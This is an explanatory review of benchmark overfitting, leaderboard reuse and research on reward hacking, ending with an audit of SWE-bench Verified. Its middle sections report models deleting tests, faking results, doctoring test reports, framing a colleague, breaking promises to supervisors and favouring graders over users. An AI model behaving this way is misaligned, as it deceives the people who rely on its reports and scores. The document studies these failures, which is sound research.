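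The proof counts the possible lists of what a developer can learn from the leaderboard, which is only when the best score improved and what the new values were. For a given way of responding to scores, each list determines the next submission without any further look at the hidden answers. Because the number of possible lists is limited, the usual statistical bound can cover all the resulting submissions at once. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best score is then at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, and that no method can do better than order $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$.

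In a test of the attack on 4,000 hidden labels, an ordinary leaderboard that reports every score to five decimal places gave the attacker a strongly inflated result. The Ladder's error stayed within what luck alone would produce. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition where little overfitting had occurred, the Ladder gave nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small.

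### What fresh test sets revealed

Developers had reused some image benchmarks for years, so overfitting should have been visible on them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two of these benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. Accuracy was 3% to 15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11% to 14% lower on the new ImageNet test set.

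Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop in accuracy to differences between the old and new images. If developers had overfitted by tuning their models to accidental features of the old images, some of the gains on those images should have vanished on the new ones. Instead, the gains largely carried over, the models kept their ranking, and the relationship between old and new accuracy was close to linear. A lower score on new tasks is evidence of benchmark overfitting only if the new tasks are of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones.

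A preserved ranking doesn't rule out all overfitting, though. Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning every model on the test set raised all the scores by similar amounts, which would also preserve the ranking. Competitions provide stronger evidence when the organisers split one pool of data, so that the final test is like the public one. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final results in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) similarly reports that public and final scores generally rose and fell together, though with considerable variance.

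Researchers have proposed several reasons for the gap between theory and practice. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who respond only to clear improvements over their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder's rule themselves. Horia Mania and colleagues (2019) argued that models in ordinary use make very similar predictions, which reduces the effect of luck, as in the correlated version of the selection example. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proved that attacks gain less when each question has many possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the attack on yes-or-no questions overstates the risk there.

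### How much does an agent take from the test?

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) proposes and tests another explanation, that successful strategies in machine learning have short descriptions. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores but often ends up with a brief recipe, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a few settings. A recipe that short can contain little information about the accidental details of a test set.

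This is hard to test on human researchers because they can't forget what they have seen, but a new AI agent starts with no memory of an earlier run. In the experiments, an "explorer" agent built on Claude Opus repeatedly edited a training program, trained a model and received the model's score on a validation set. The eight datasets covered tables, images, text, image generation and reward modelling. The researchers kept a separate holdout set that no agent could use. They then restricted the flow of information in two ways.

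For *output compression*, another agent read the explorer's records and wrote a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). One prompt included "VGG-style CNN with BatchNorm, channels 32,32,64,64". A fresh "reproducer" agent received only the prompt, the training data and some starter code. If the reproducer matched the explorer's validation score, the prompt contained everything the explorer had learned from the validation set that was needed for that score.

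The mathematics is the same kind of counting as for the Ladder. Suppose there are $|\mathcal M|$ possible messages, and each leads to one model without any further look at the validation set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference between validation error and true error for all those models is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Shorter messages allow fewer possible models, so there are fewer chances for one to look good by luck. However, the bound is a weak guarantee for these prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, prompts of up to 32 tokens, 5,000 validation examples and $\delta = 0.05$, it allows an error of about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose, because it treats gibberish as just as likely as a sensible recipe. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model, so a close match is evidence about the explorer's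 model but not a guarantee.

The explorers' validation and holdout scores stayed close together on all eight datasets. The explorers set a new validation record 41 times, and reproducers with 32-token prompts matched 38 of these. The three they missed were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Reproducers with an empty prompt did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts were conveying real information. In one language-modelling run, the recipe still worked with a 16-token prompt but failed with 8 tokens.

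A reproducer counted as a "match" if its score was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms, so 89.3% would match 94%. That margin is larger than any inflation Fregonara and colleagues measured, so these matches are evidence against large overfitting but provide little evidence about an inflation of one or two points.

For *input compression*, the explorer received a single bit after each attempt, showing whether the model had beaten the running best. This is a stricter version of the Ladder, which also reveals the new best score. With at most 50 attempts, about 14 million patterns of answers can lead to the seventh improvement. The bound depends on the logarithm of that number, and with 5,000 validation examples it guarantees that the validation score at the seventh improvement is within 4.7 points of the true one. A sharper formula for classification tasks roughly halves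 this margin when accuracy is high.

On the holdout sets of all eight datasets, agents given one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed agents given full scores. On the five classification datasets, their validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points. Apparently the agents used the scores mainly to choose between clearly different approaches and rarely needed the exact numbers.

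The explanation also predicts that a short prompt cannot pass on an explorer's advantage if that advantage comes from peculiarities of the validation set. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers full access to the validation examples and told them to maximise validation accuracy by any means. For several datasets, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels, which rewards memorisation. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result.

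Reproducers, this time with 128-token prompts, failed to match the explorer at each of the 38 overfitted checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce therefore detected overfitting with 100% sensitivity and 91% specificity.

This is a good test of overfitting by memorisation. The explorers trained on the validation examples, and a prompt of 128 tokens can't carry thousands of examples. Gradual tuning in response to scores might instead produce a slightly odd learning rate or network size, which could easily fit into a prompt. The researchers deliberately used a strong case of overfitting and didn't try to cover the subtle ones. Both bottlenecks would also fail if the underlying language model had memorised validation data before the experiment began, because that information would bypass the prompt and the one-bit answers.

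### Many ways to be best

The Ladder works because few submissions to a single ranking set a new record. Benchmarks for language models often report separate scores for many tasks, and users weight them differently. Suppose three models are tested on two tasks. The first has error rates of 10% and 90%, the second has 40% on both, and the third has 90% and 10%. Each model is best under some weighting, so a leaderboard that supports every weighting has to reveal something about all three.

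Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, worked out how the required test set size grows with the number of submissions, $k$. For a fixed number of criteria, it grows only with $\log k$. But once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of $\log k$, it grows like $\sqrt{k}$, as fast as if the benchmark had to give an accurate score for every submission. This is a worst-case result, but it doesn't require very many criteria, because $\log k$ rises so slowly. The $\sqrt{k}$ growth remains even if the leaderboard shows only an approximate winner and no scores.

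They also attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. For each benchmark, they took two real models and created thousands of random routers, which send each question to one model or the other. As in the attack on yes-or-no questions, they combined the promising routers by majority vote. One leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, while the other showed a router's score on each task if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task.

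A *false winner* is a final router that ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. This happened in an average of 48.5% of trials with feedback on overall records and 95.2% with the richer feedback. On the benchmark HELM Lite, the rates were 0.8% and 99.2%. No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial.

These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. Their result weakens the argument that people are protected from overfitting if they respond only to clear improvements. This may be true when there is one score to improve, but the protection can fail when there are many.

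### Automated improvement on a reused test

Agents that improve themselves reuse tests faster than people do. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a self-improvement loop for 200 rounds. In each round, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover, and the loop applied a promotion rule to a fixed set of examples to decide whether to adopt one of them. The researchers then tested each adopted change on 50,000 examples that the loop never used, and counted it as a false improvement if the program did no better on them.

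With a fixed set of 2,000 examples, the worst of the rules modelled on current systems produced 89 false promotions across 30 runs, or 20.7% of the changes it adopted. Yet its final score was only 0.47 points too high, and the programs it ended with were 6.7 points better than the starting program on unused examples. The false promotions had little effect on the total, so the benchmark was a reliable guide to whether the program had improved. But anyone using it to identify which changes had helped would have been wrong about one in five of them.

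Under the researchers' own rule, REUSE, the proposing model learns only which change, if any, was promoted, and promotion requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. By round 10, after two promotions with eight candidates per round, there are 36 possible pairs of rounds for the promotions and 64 possible pairs of winners, which makes 2,304 histories. REUSE divides its permitted error among the comparisons that could follow from each history. It made no false promotions and ended with an improvement of 7.0 points, equal to the best of the other rules.

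The experiment doesn't isolate the harm from adapting to earlier results. A simpler rule, which corrected for the number of comparisons but ignored adaptation, also made no false promotions. It was too cautious, though, and gained only 2.4 points on the smaller test set. On 10,000 examples it gained 6.9 points, close to REUSE's 7.2. Selection and repeated testing may therefore account for most of the false promotions in this loop, which covers one fairly simple classification task.

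### When to expect overfitting

Most of the reassuring results come from large test sets. Bertran and colleagues used between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples for nearly all their datasets, whereas CAISI's check of o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified covered 498 tasks. With 500 tasks and the same one-bit feedback and limits on attempts, the general bound at the seventh improvement widens from 4.7 points to about 15. Actual overfitting may be much smaller, but a bound that wide cannot settle most comparisons between leading models.

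The risk of overfitting is greater when the differences between candidates are small. If one approach is ten points better than another, a developer who picks the higher score will usually pick the better system. Late in development, when most changes improve a system by only a fraction of a point, a larger share of apparent gains will be due to chance. In a large reanalysis of hyperparameter tuning, cited by Bertran and colleagues, Lennart Schneider and colleagues found that this kind of overfitting was common and usually mild, but occasionally made the tuned settings perform worse than the defaults.

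Overfitting also depends on how much feedback a developer gets. A single score or a yes-or-no answer gives the developer little to fit, while separate results for every task give more. Access to the test items makes memorisation possible, which is how Hasan's small models and Bertran's misdirected explorers produced their large gaps. The number of attempts has a weak effect when the attempts are independent, but may have a strong one when each builds on the last.

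Even mild score inflation can distort comparisons between models if it is uneven. If every laboratory has tuned on the same public test to a similar degree, the ranking may be correct even though all the scores are too high. But a model that nobody tuned on that test, whether new or old, would look worse relative to the others than it really is.

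## Does cheating on a task show that training rewarded cheating?

When a finished model cheats on a benchmark or a user's task, it earns no reward for cheating, because its training is over. This is commonly called "reward hacking", which suggests that the model learned to cheat because training rewarded similar cheating. That is probably true in some cases, but a record of the cheating isn't enough to show it, and researchers have also produced models that cheat without rewarding similar cheating in training.

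### Misspecified rewards and task gaming

The online post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two phenomena that are both called reward hacking. *Misspecified-reward exploitation* happens when a model earns high reward during training through a strategy that its developers would have preferred not to reward. *Task gaming* happens when a model cheats on a task set in the prompt.

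Whether a version of a model shows misspecified-reward exploitation depends on the reward used to train that version and the reward its developers would have wanted, so nobody can diagnose it from the model's behaviour alone.

A single transcript can show task gaming, because task gaming is a behaviour. The post takes an example from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what the script did. After a few failed attempts, the model rewrote the script to copy a reference model and add random noise to the copy's weights, which made the copy look fine-tuned. The transcript shows that the model cheated, but not whether training ever rewarded anything like it.

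Exploiting a misspecified reward and cheating on a task can each occur without the other. A reward model may favour flattery more than its developers intended, and a model trained against it then becomes sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. This model exploits a misspecified reward but isn't cheating on a task in its prompt. The post also mentions speculation that sound training could teach a model to be persistent, and that this persistence could turn into cheating when a task is too hard.

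There is better evidence for another route, training on documents that discuss reward hacking. Anthropic researchers studied this, and the post cites their work as a case in which such documents induced task gaming. The documents contained no tasks to cheat on, so no checker had rewarded the model for cheating.

This distinction is separate from the one between the three failures. The tangled date function and the doctored test report would both be misspecified-reward exploitation if they earned reward in training. If a finished model produced them for a user, the doctored report would be task gaming, while the tangled function might just be poor work. A repair recalled from training data may be neither, but an agent that looks up the answer during a test is gaming the task.

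### What should the cheating be called?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects to using the term "reward hacking" for cheating by a model that has finished training. In the traditional examples, a flawed objective gives the behaviour a high score. Byrnes asks what objective gives a high score to OpenAI's o3 when it deletes a unit test while working for a user. The user didn't want the test deleted, and deleting it doesn't satisfy the literal request to debug the code. If the prompt also said not to cheat, the model did the opposite of what it was told.

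The objection also applies to the term "specification gaming", which some researchers prefer. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Deleting the test doesn't satisfy the literal specification either.

Byrnes's argument is strongest when nobody is scoring the work. In an evaluation, a program returns a score, and an agent can raise that score without doing the task. The score is a proxy even if it isn't used as a reward. Suppose two laboratories run the same agent in the same environment, and it deletes the same test in both runs. One laboratory trains the agent on the score and the other only records it. The traditional usage gives the two runs different names, although the checker has the same fault in both and needs the same repair.

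METR keeps the term "reward hacking" because its report on cheating by frontier models attributes the behaviour to training that rewarded similar cheating. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, an experiment designed to test whether such training has to be the cause, calls it a likely explanation for today's frontier models. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* replies that METR's results don't fully support the claim, because persistence or some other habit learned in training that didn't reward cheating could produce the same transcripts.

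That reply seems right as far as the transcripts go. METR's explanation may well be correct, but confirming it would require training records or controlled experiments. A name that assumes the cause also makes other causes easier to overlook. The post recommends keeping "reward hacking" for exploitation of a misspecified training reward and calling the rest "task gaming". That would remove the assumption, though "reward hacking" would still cover both flawed criteria and faulty checkers.

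### Cheating learned from honest answers

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to produce a cheating model by training it only on honest answers. They used short programming problems, each with a few tests, one of which was wrong. One problem asked for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, and a test expected the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. A correct function fails that test, so a model has to add a special case for those inputs to pass every test.

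The researchers first asked GPT-4o-mini to solve the problems under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) that urged it to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing. It cheated in 28% of its answers. They then sampled ten answers per problem to find honest ones and removed any remaining cheats, including two or three that a judging model had missed but they caught by hand. This left 146 examples. Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt, so the honest answers appeared to follow from an ordinary request.

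The trained model cheated significantly more often than the original model on new problems from the same collection. When the researchers trained on the honest answers with the system prompt left in place, the model cheated less.

The reasoning before the answers is the likely explanation. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In one passage, the model considered building "a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations" before writing the correct function. Fine-tuning without the system prompt taught the model to think about the tests unprompted, and on new problems this thinking ended in cheating more often.

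Azarbal and colleagues also trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's answers, to test whether the data carried the tendency to cheat through a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. All three cheated more than copies trained with the system prompt left in, so such a signal can't be the whole explanation. The results suggest that this training raises cheating mainly in models that rarely considered it before.

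The researchers didn't test training on the answers without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct check of their explanation. They also used only supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning, on selected examples from a model that had been urged to cheat. Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is "almost certainly not" why frontier models cheat today. The experiment shows that cheating can arise without rewarded cheating, but it doesn't estimate how often cheating has other causes.

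The labels were perfect for final answers but did not cover the reasoning. If the developers wanted a model that didn't plan around the tests, their criterion left that out, and such an omission can lead to reward hacking in the narrow sense. However, no checker accepted a wrong answer, and no cheating answer received credit. A developer who removed every false positive from training could still end up with a model that games tasks.

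### When training does reward the cheating

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models whose training did reward cheating. The study used coding environments from Anthropic's own model training. The models first learned of certain exploits from either their prompts or synthetic documents. They began to use the exploits during reinforcement learning, and then also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers call this kind of spread *emergent misalignment*.

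Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). As in the original, they left three exploits open. A program could redefine equality so that every comparison was true, exit with a success code before the tests checked anything, or alter the test report so that failures appeared as passes. All three are verifier hacking, and the last is nearly the same trick as the doctored report on the date function.

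In one experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models, ranging from 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them in most settings. When the models learned about the exploits only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Before any reinforcement learning, models trained on the documents cheated very rarely unless the prompt encouraged it. In this experiment, knowing about the exploits rarely led to cheating on its own, and the reward made cheating common.

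The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model tried to frame a colleague in 65% of runs of one test, but misbehaved in at most 5.5% of runs on each of the other three. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than a copy trained the same way with the exploits disabled. The comparison was less clear for the smaller model because its copy had also become more prone to misbehaviour. In two models, the synthetic documents increased misbehaviour before reinforcement learning started, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues reported no such effect.

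Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. With only three exploits available, a model can memorise them instead of learning anything more general. Larger models, or models that associate cheating more strongly with bad character, might also generalise further. None of these explanations has been tested, so the replication supports the claim that models learn to cheat from a faulty checker more firmly than the claim that the cheating generalises.

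MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread from hacking to other misbehavior by telling models during training that hacking was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The checker still rewards the false solution, but the model no longer disobeys an instruction by using the exploit, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience along with it. Because the prompt permits the exploit, using it is no longer task gaming, but it is still misspecified-reward exploitation if the developers still want working programs.

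The replication gives weaker support here too. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model six times, each with a different prompt about hacking. It learned to cheat in every run, and fastest when prompted to cheat. On two tests of wider misbehaviour, the highest rates came from runs with inoculation prompts, which are meant to lower them. This doesn't refute the original finding, because there was only one run per prompt and the runs used a setting that later experiments linked to less misbehaviour overall. Inoculation prompting is meant to change what a model generalises from cheating, and it leaves the verifier as easy to fool as before.

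A lack of cheating also doesn't show that training was clean. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes models fine-tuned on examples of exploits and then tested on 13 new types. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new exploits when the prompt told them to look. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Someone who saw only that last result might have concluded that Qwen had never been trained on cheating.

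### Do models pursue the reward itself?

Even when training has rewarded cheating, the model may not be trying to get reward. Alex Turner, who worked on the perfect-labels experiment, argued in a 2022 essay, quoted in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, that "what reward actually does is reinforce computations which lead to it." A model that has often earned reward by hard-coding test answers may hard-code them out of habit or because it treats passing the tests as the task, rather than to get reward.

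Turner has since applied the argument to cheating by language models. He argues that nearly all the observed cases are unintended ways of appearing to complete a task, not evidence that a model seeks reward for its own sake. He points out that when Anthropic researchers led a model step by step towards changing its own reward function, the model almost never did so.

Turner is right that cheating alone doesn't reveal a motive, but the rarity of tampering doesn't either, since a model could choose ordinary actions because it believes they will earn reward. Turner acknowledged that researchers lacked experiments on this possibility. He also withdrew an original argument that assumed a system could not know about reward early in training, but language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

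In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They measure it experimentally by changing that belief and recording how the behaviour changes.

They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards some feature $f$ of a program and users who prefer its opposite. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy's programs have the feature, $G$ the grader and $D$ the opposing party, the measure is

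$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The documents must also include an opposing party, because if they mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might infer that users wanted the same thing and change its behaviour for their sake. In early trials without an opposing party, the method failed to identify whom a model had been trained to please.

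The researchers applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The features were harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Its choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two.

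The next experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its coding task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
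| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded completion therefore changed little, while learning that it rewarded honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. In a second test, where the model had to falsify reports to succeed, the gap was also small early in training and large late.

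The behaviour came to depend more on beliefs about the grader, but that doesn't mean the model reasoned about the grader more. In the researchers' own tests of reward-seeking, the early and late versions reasoned openly about graders at about the same rate, in 30–32% of transcripts. But earlier work by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya found that such reasoning increased over the same training run. OpenAI reports that by the end the reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

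A model's written reasoning does not reliably show why it acted as it did. In some of Golechha's runs with a penalty for moving away from the base model, the models reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a cheat.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and they depend on the models having absorbed invented facts. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four evaluations the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this happened because that model was only weakly trained, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

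They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat by editing unit-test files. On one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so training that rewarded one kind of verifier hacking seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

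o3's reward-seeking didn't necessarily come from rewarded cheating. Following the grader also earns reward when the checker is sound, so training could strengthen it even if the checker never passed a wrong solution. But hacks are common in laboratories' coding environments, and the o3 comparison can't separate the effect of rewarding them from the effect of rewarding correct work. The study also doesn't refute Turner's claim about reward as an end in itself, because its measure doesn't distinguish a model that values reward from one that pursues it to protect some other goal.

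### How reward-seeking blurs the line

For a reward-seeking model, earning a high score is a task even if nobody assigned it. In one hand-picked transcript, a late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number and also given stray data indicating that a grader rewarded even ones, and it answered 4. Sycophancy can work the same way. A model that flatters people because it has inferred that flattery scores well is exploiting a misspecified reward and, in effect, cheating at the task of earning reward.

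*Confusion around the term reward hacking* says that its two categories nearly merge for such a model, but that nobody has yet observed one. The o3 results weaken that second claim, although the tendency they show varies with the setting. Such a tendency can also produce misbehaviour that no grader would reward. For example, OpenAI describes how a model can recognise a safety test in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards obeying them.

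The same disposition could produce more than one of the three failures. An agent repairing the date function might write tangled code if it thought only the tests counted, and falsify the report if it thought nobody would inspect the settings. Fixing the checker could change which of these the agent does without making it less dependent on the grader. Benchmark overfitting is partly separate. A reward-seeking agent might search for leaked answers during a test, but a model that has memorised a published repair can reproduce it without any belief about who is grading.

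## How do the three failures mix in AI agents?

A chatbot taking an exam can only submit answers, but an agent repairing the date function works on the machine where the tests run. It can also read the project's history and often the web, and it has probably been trained on thousands of similar repairs with similar test suites. A weak criterion, an exploited checker and a leaked answer may each contribute to its score.

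Training tasks and test tasks can come from the same source. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a program that automatically turns repairs in public software projects into tasks for coding agents. It has produced more than 21,000 tasks suitable for training, and it also supplies fresh tasks for testing. Fresh tasks guard against memorised answers. But if such a program put the same flaw in every task, an agent that learned to exploit that flaw in training would score well on the fresh tasks too.

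An agent with several shortcuts available doesn't necessarily take them all. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks in a workspace that held both the scoring script and the test data, and asked them only to improve the score. The agents altered the scoring in half of runs and never opened the test data during training. The rate was exactly half for both of the small models tested, so perhaps one of the two agent designs always tampered and the other never did. The figure is poor evidence of how often agents tamper in general.

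### Code that fits only the visible tests

The hardest case to classify is the date function that stores the right answers for the dozen pairs of dates in the test suite. It could be reward hacking or verifier hacking, depending on the stated criterion. It also looks like overfitting, because it gets all the pairs in the test suite right and nearly all others wrong. The test suite is both a checker and a finite sample of the behaviour the program should have.

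However, the program overfits, not the model. Given a fresh task with visible tests, the same agent can store those answers too and pass again. Its score doesn't fall on fresh tasks under the same checker, so this is not benchmark overfitting. By contrast, a model that has memorised published repairs writes programs that work on any dates, but it fails on new tasks.

A little arithmetic shows why it matters who has seen the tests. Suppose a program is wrong on a share $r$ of all inputs, and its author wrote it without seeing the tests. If the tests are a random sample of $k$ inputs, it passes them all with probability

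$$(1-r)^k.$$

A program that is wrong on half of all inputs passes a dozen tests about once in 4,096 attempts. If a repair tool tries 1,000 such programs independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. This calculation no longer applies once an agent can read the tests, because the agent can write a program that passes any number of them.

Researchers in automatic program repair encountered this problem long before language models wrote code, and called it *patch overfitting*. Tools such as GenProg made many small edits to a faulty program and kept one that passed the tests. In 2015 Edward Smith and colleagues tested the resulting patches on test suites the tools had not used. The patches were unlikely to improve the results on those suites, and they were worse when the original tests covered less of the program. Novice programmers also wrote patches that overfitted the original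 tests.

In the same year, Zichao Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches that GenProg and two similar tools had reported. Most amounted to deleting some of the program's functions. Most had also failed the original tests, but errors in the evaluation software had hidden this. The episode combined a faulty checker with overfitted patches. The optimiser was a simple search with no training or motive.

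Weak tests inflate the scores of language models too, even when the models can't read the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded the tests for HumanEval, an older set of short Python problems, by a factor of 80. Pass rates fell by up to 19–29%.

### How SWE-bench Verified grades a repair

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 repairs to public software, and for two years AI companies used it as a standard measure of coding ability. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task comes from an issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 Python projects. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix. The checker runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other set already passes on the old code and should still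 pass, which checks that the change broke nothing else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

The tests came with the original human fix, so they can depend on choices that its author happened to make. OpenAI created the Verified set in 2024 to remove such problems. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an independent description of the benchmark, put the remaining error rate at 5–10%.

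In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required specific implementation details. In another 26, they checked for functions that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 7 had other faults.

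One task is to make a diagram tool display Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another task, the tests cover all three issues that the original fix dealt with, but the description covers only one.

These faults lower scores because they reject correct work. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, the 82 flawed ones make up 16.4% of the total, well above Epoch AI's estimate.

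Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had the same problem. *Benchmarks as Software* reports defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Fixing these tasks raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking.

### How memory helps with a bad test

A test that rejects correct work can still inflate a score if the model has memorised the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`. The task description did not explicitly ask for it, so a programmer who had read only the description would have had little reason to add it. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web framework under repair, had added such a parameter at about version 4.1, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

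A capable model passes a fair test whether or not it has seen the fix, but it needs luck or memory to pass one that requires an arbitrary name. If two equally skilled models solve all 418 tasks with no known flaw, and one also solves 31 flawed tasks because it remembers their hidden requirements, that model scores 89.8% and the other 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. Recall on this scale could produce an apparent advance of about that size, though the audit doesn't establish that it did.

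OpenAI then looked for memorised fixes more widely. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the fix, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns, adapting its approach. All three models reproduced details of published fixes, sometimes almost word for word, and a judging model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. This is good evidence that all three had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't measure how much the exposure raised their scores. A comparison with fresh tasks comes closer to measuring this, and *SWE-rebench* concludes from such a comparison that contamination may have inflated some models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

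So the audit found a faulty verifier and signs of benchmark overfitting, but not verifier hacking, because the fixes the models remembered passed the tests and resolved the issues. Any overfitting could have happened without anyone targeting the benchmark, because developers train models to predict large amounts of public text, which included the fixes. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommends that other developers do the same.

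### Passing repairs that maintainers would reject

The same benchmark also accepts some incorrect patches. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker, allowed repeated attempts, found a patch known to be wrong that still passed on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. It did the same on at least 25% of tasks in R2E-Gym, a collection used for training coding agents, so the weakness affects both training and testing. Because the attacker was searching for wrong patches that pass, these figures measure the share of tasks that can be exploited, not the share of ordinary agents' passing patches that are wrong.

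For ordinary agents, the best evidence is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. METR asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

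That figure already allows for disagreement among reviewers. When METR resubmitted the human fixes that the projects had originally accepted, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore expressed the models' acceptance rates as a percentage of that baseline. The adjusted rates were still about 24 points below the automated test scores.

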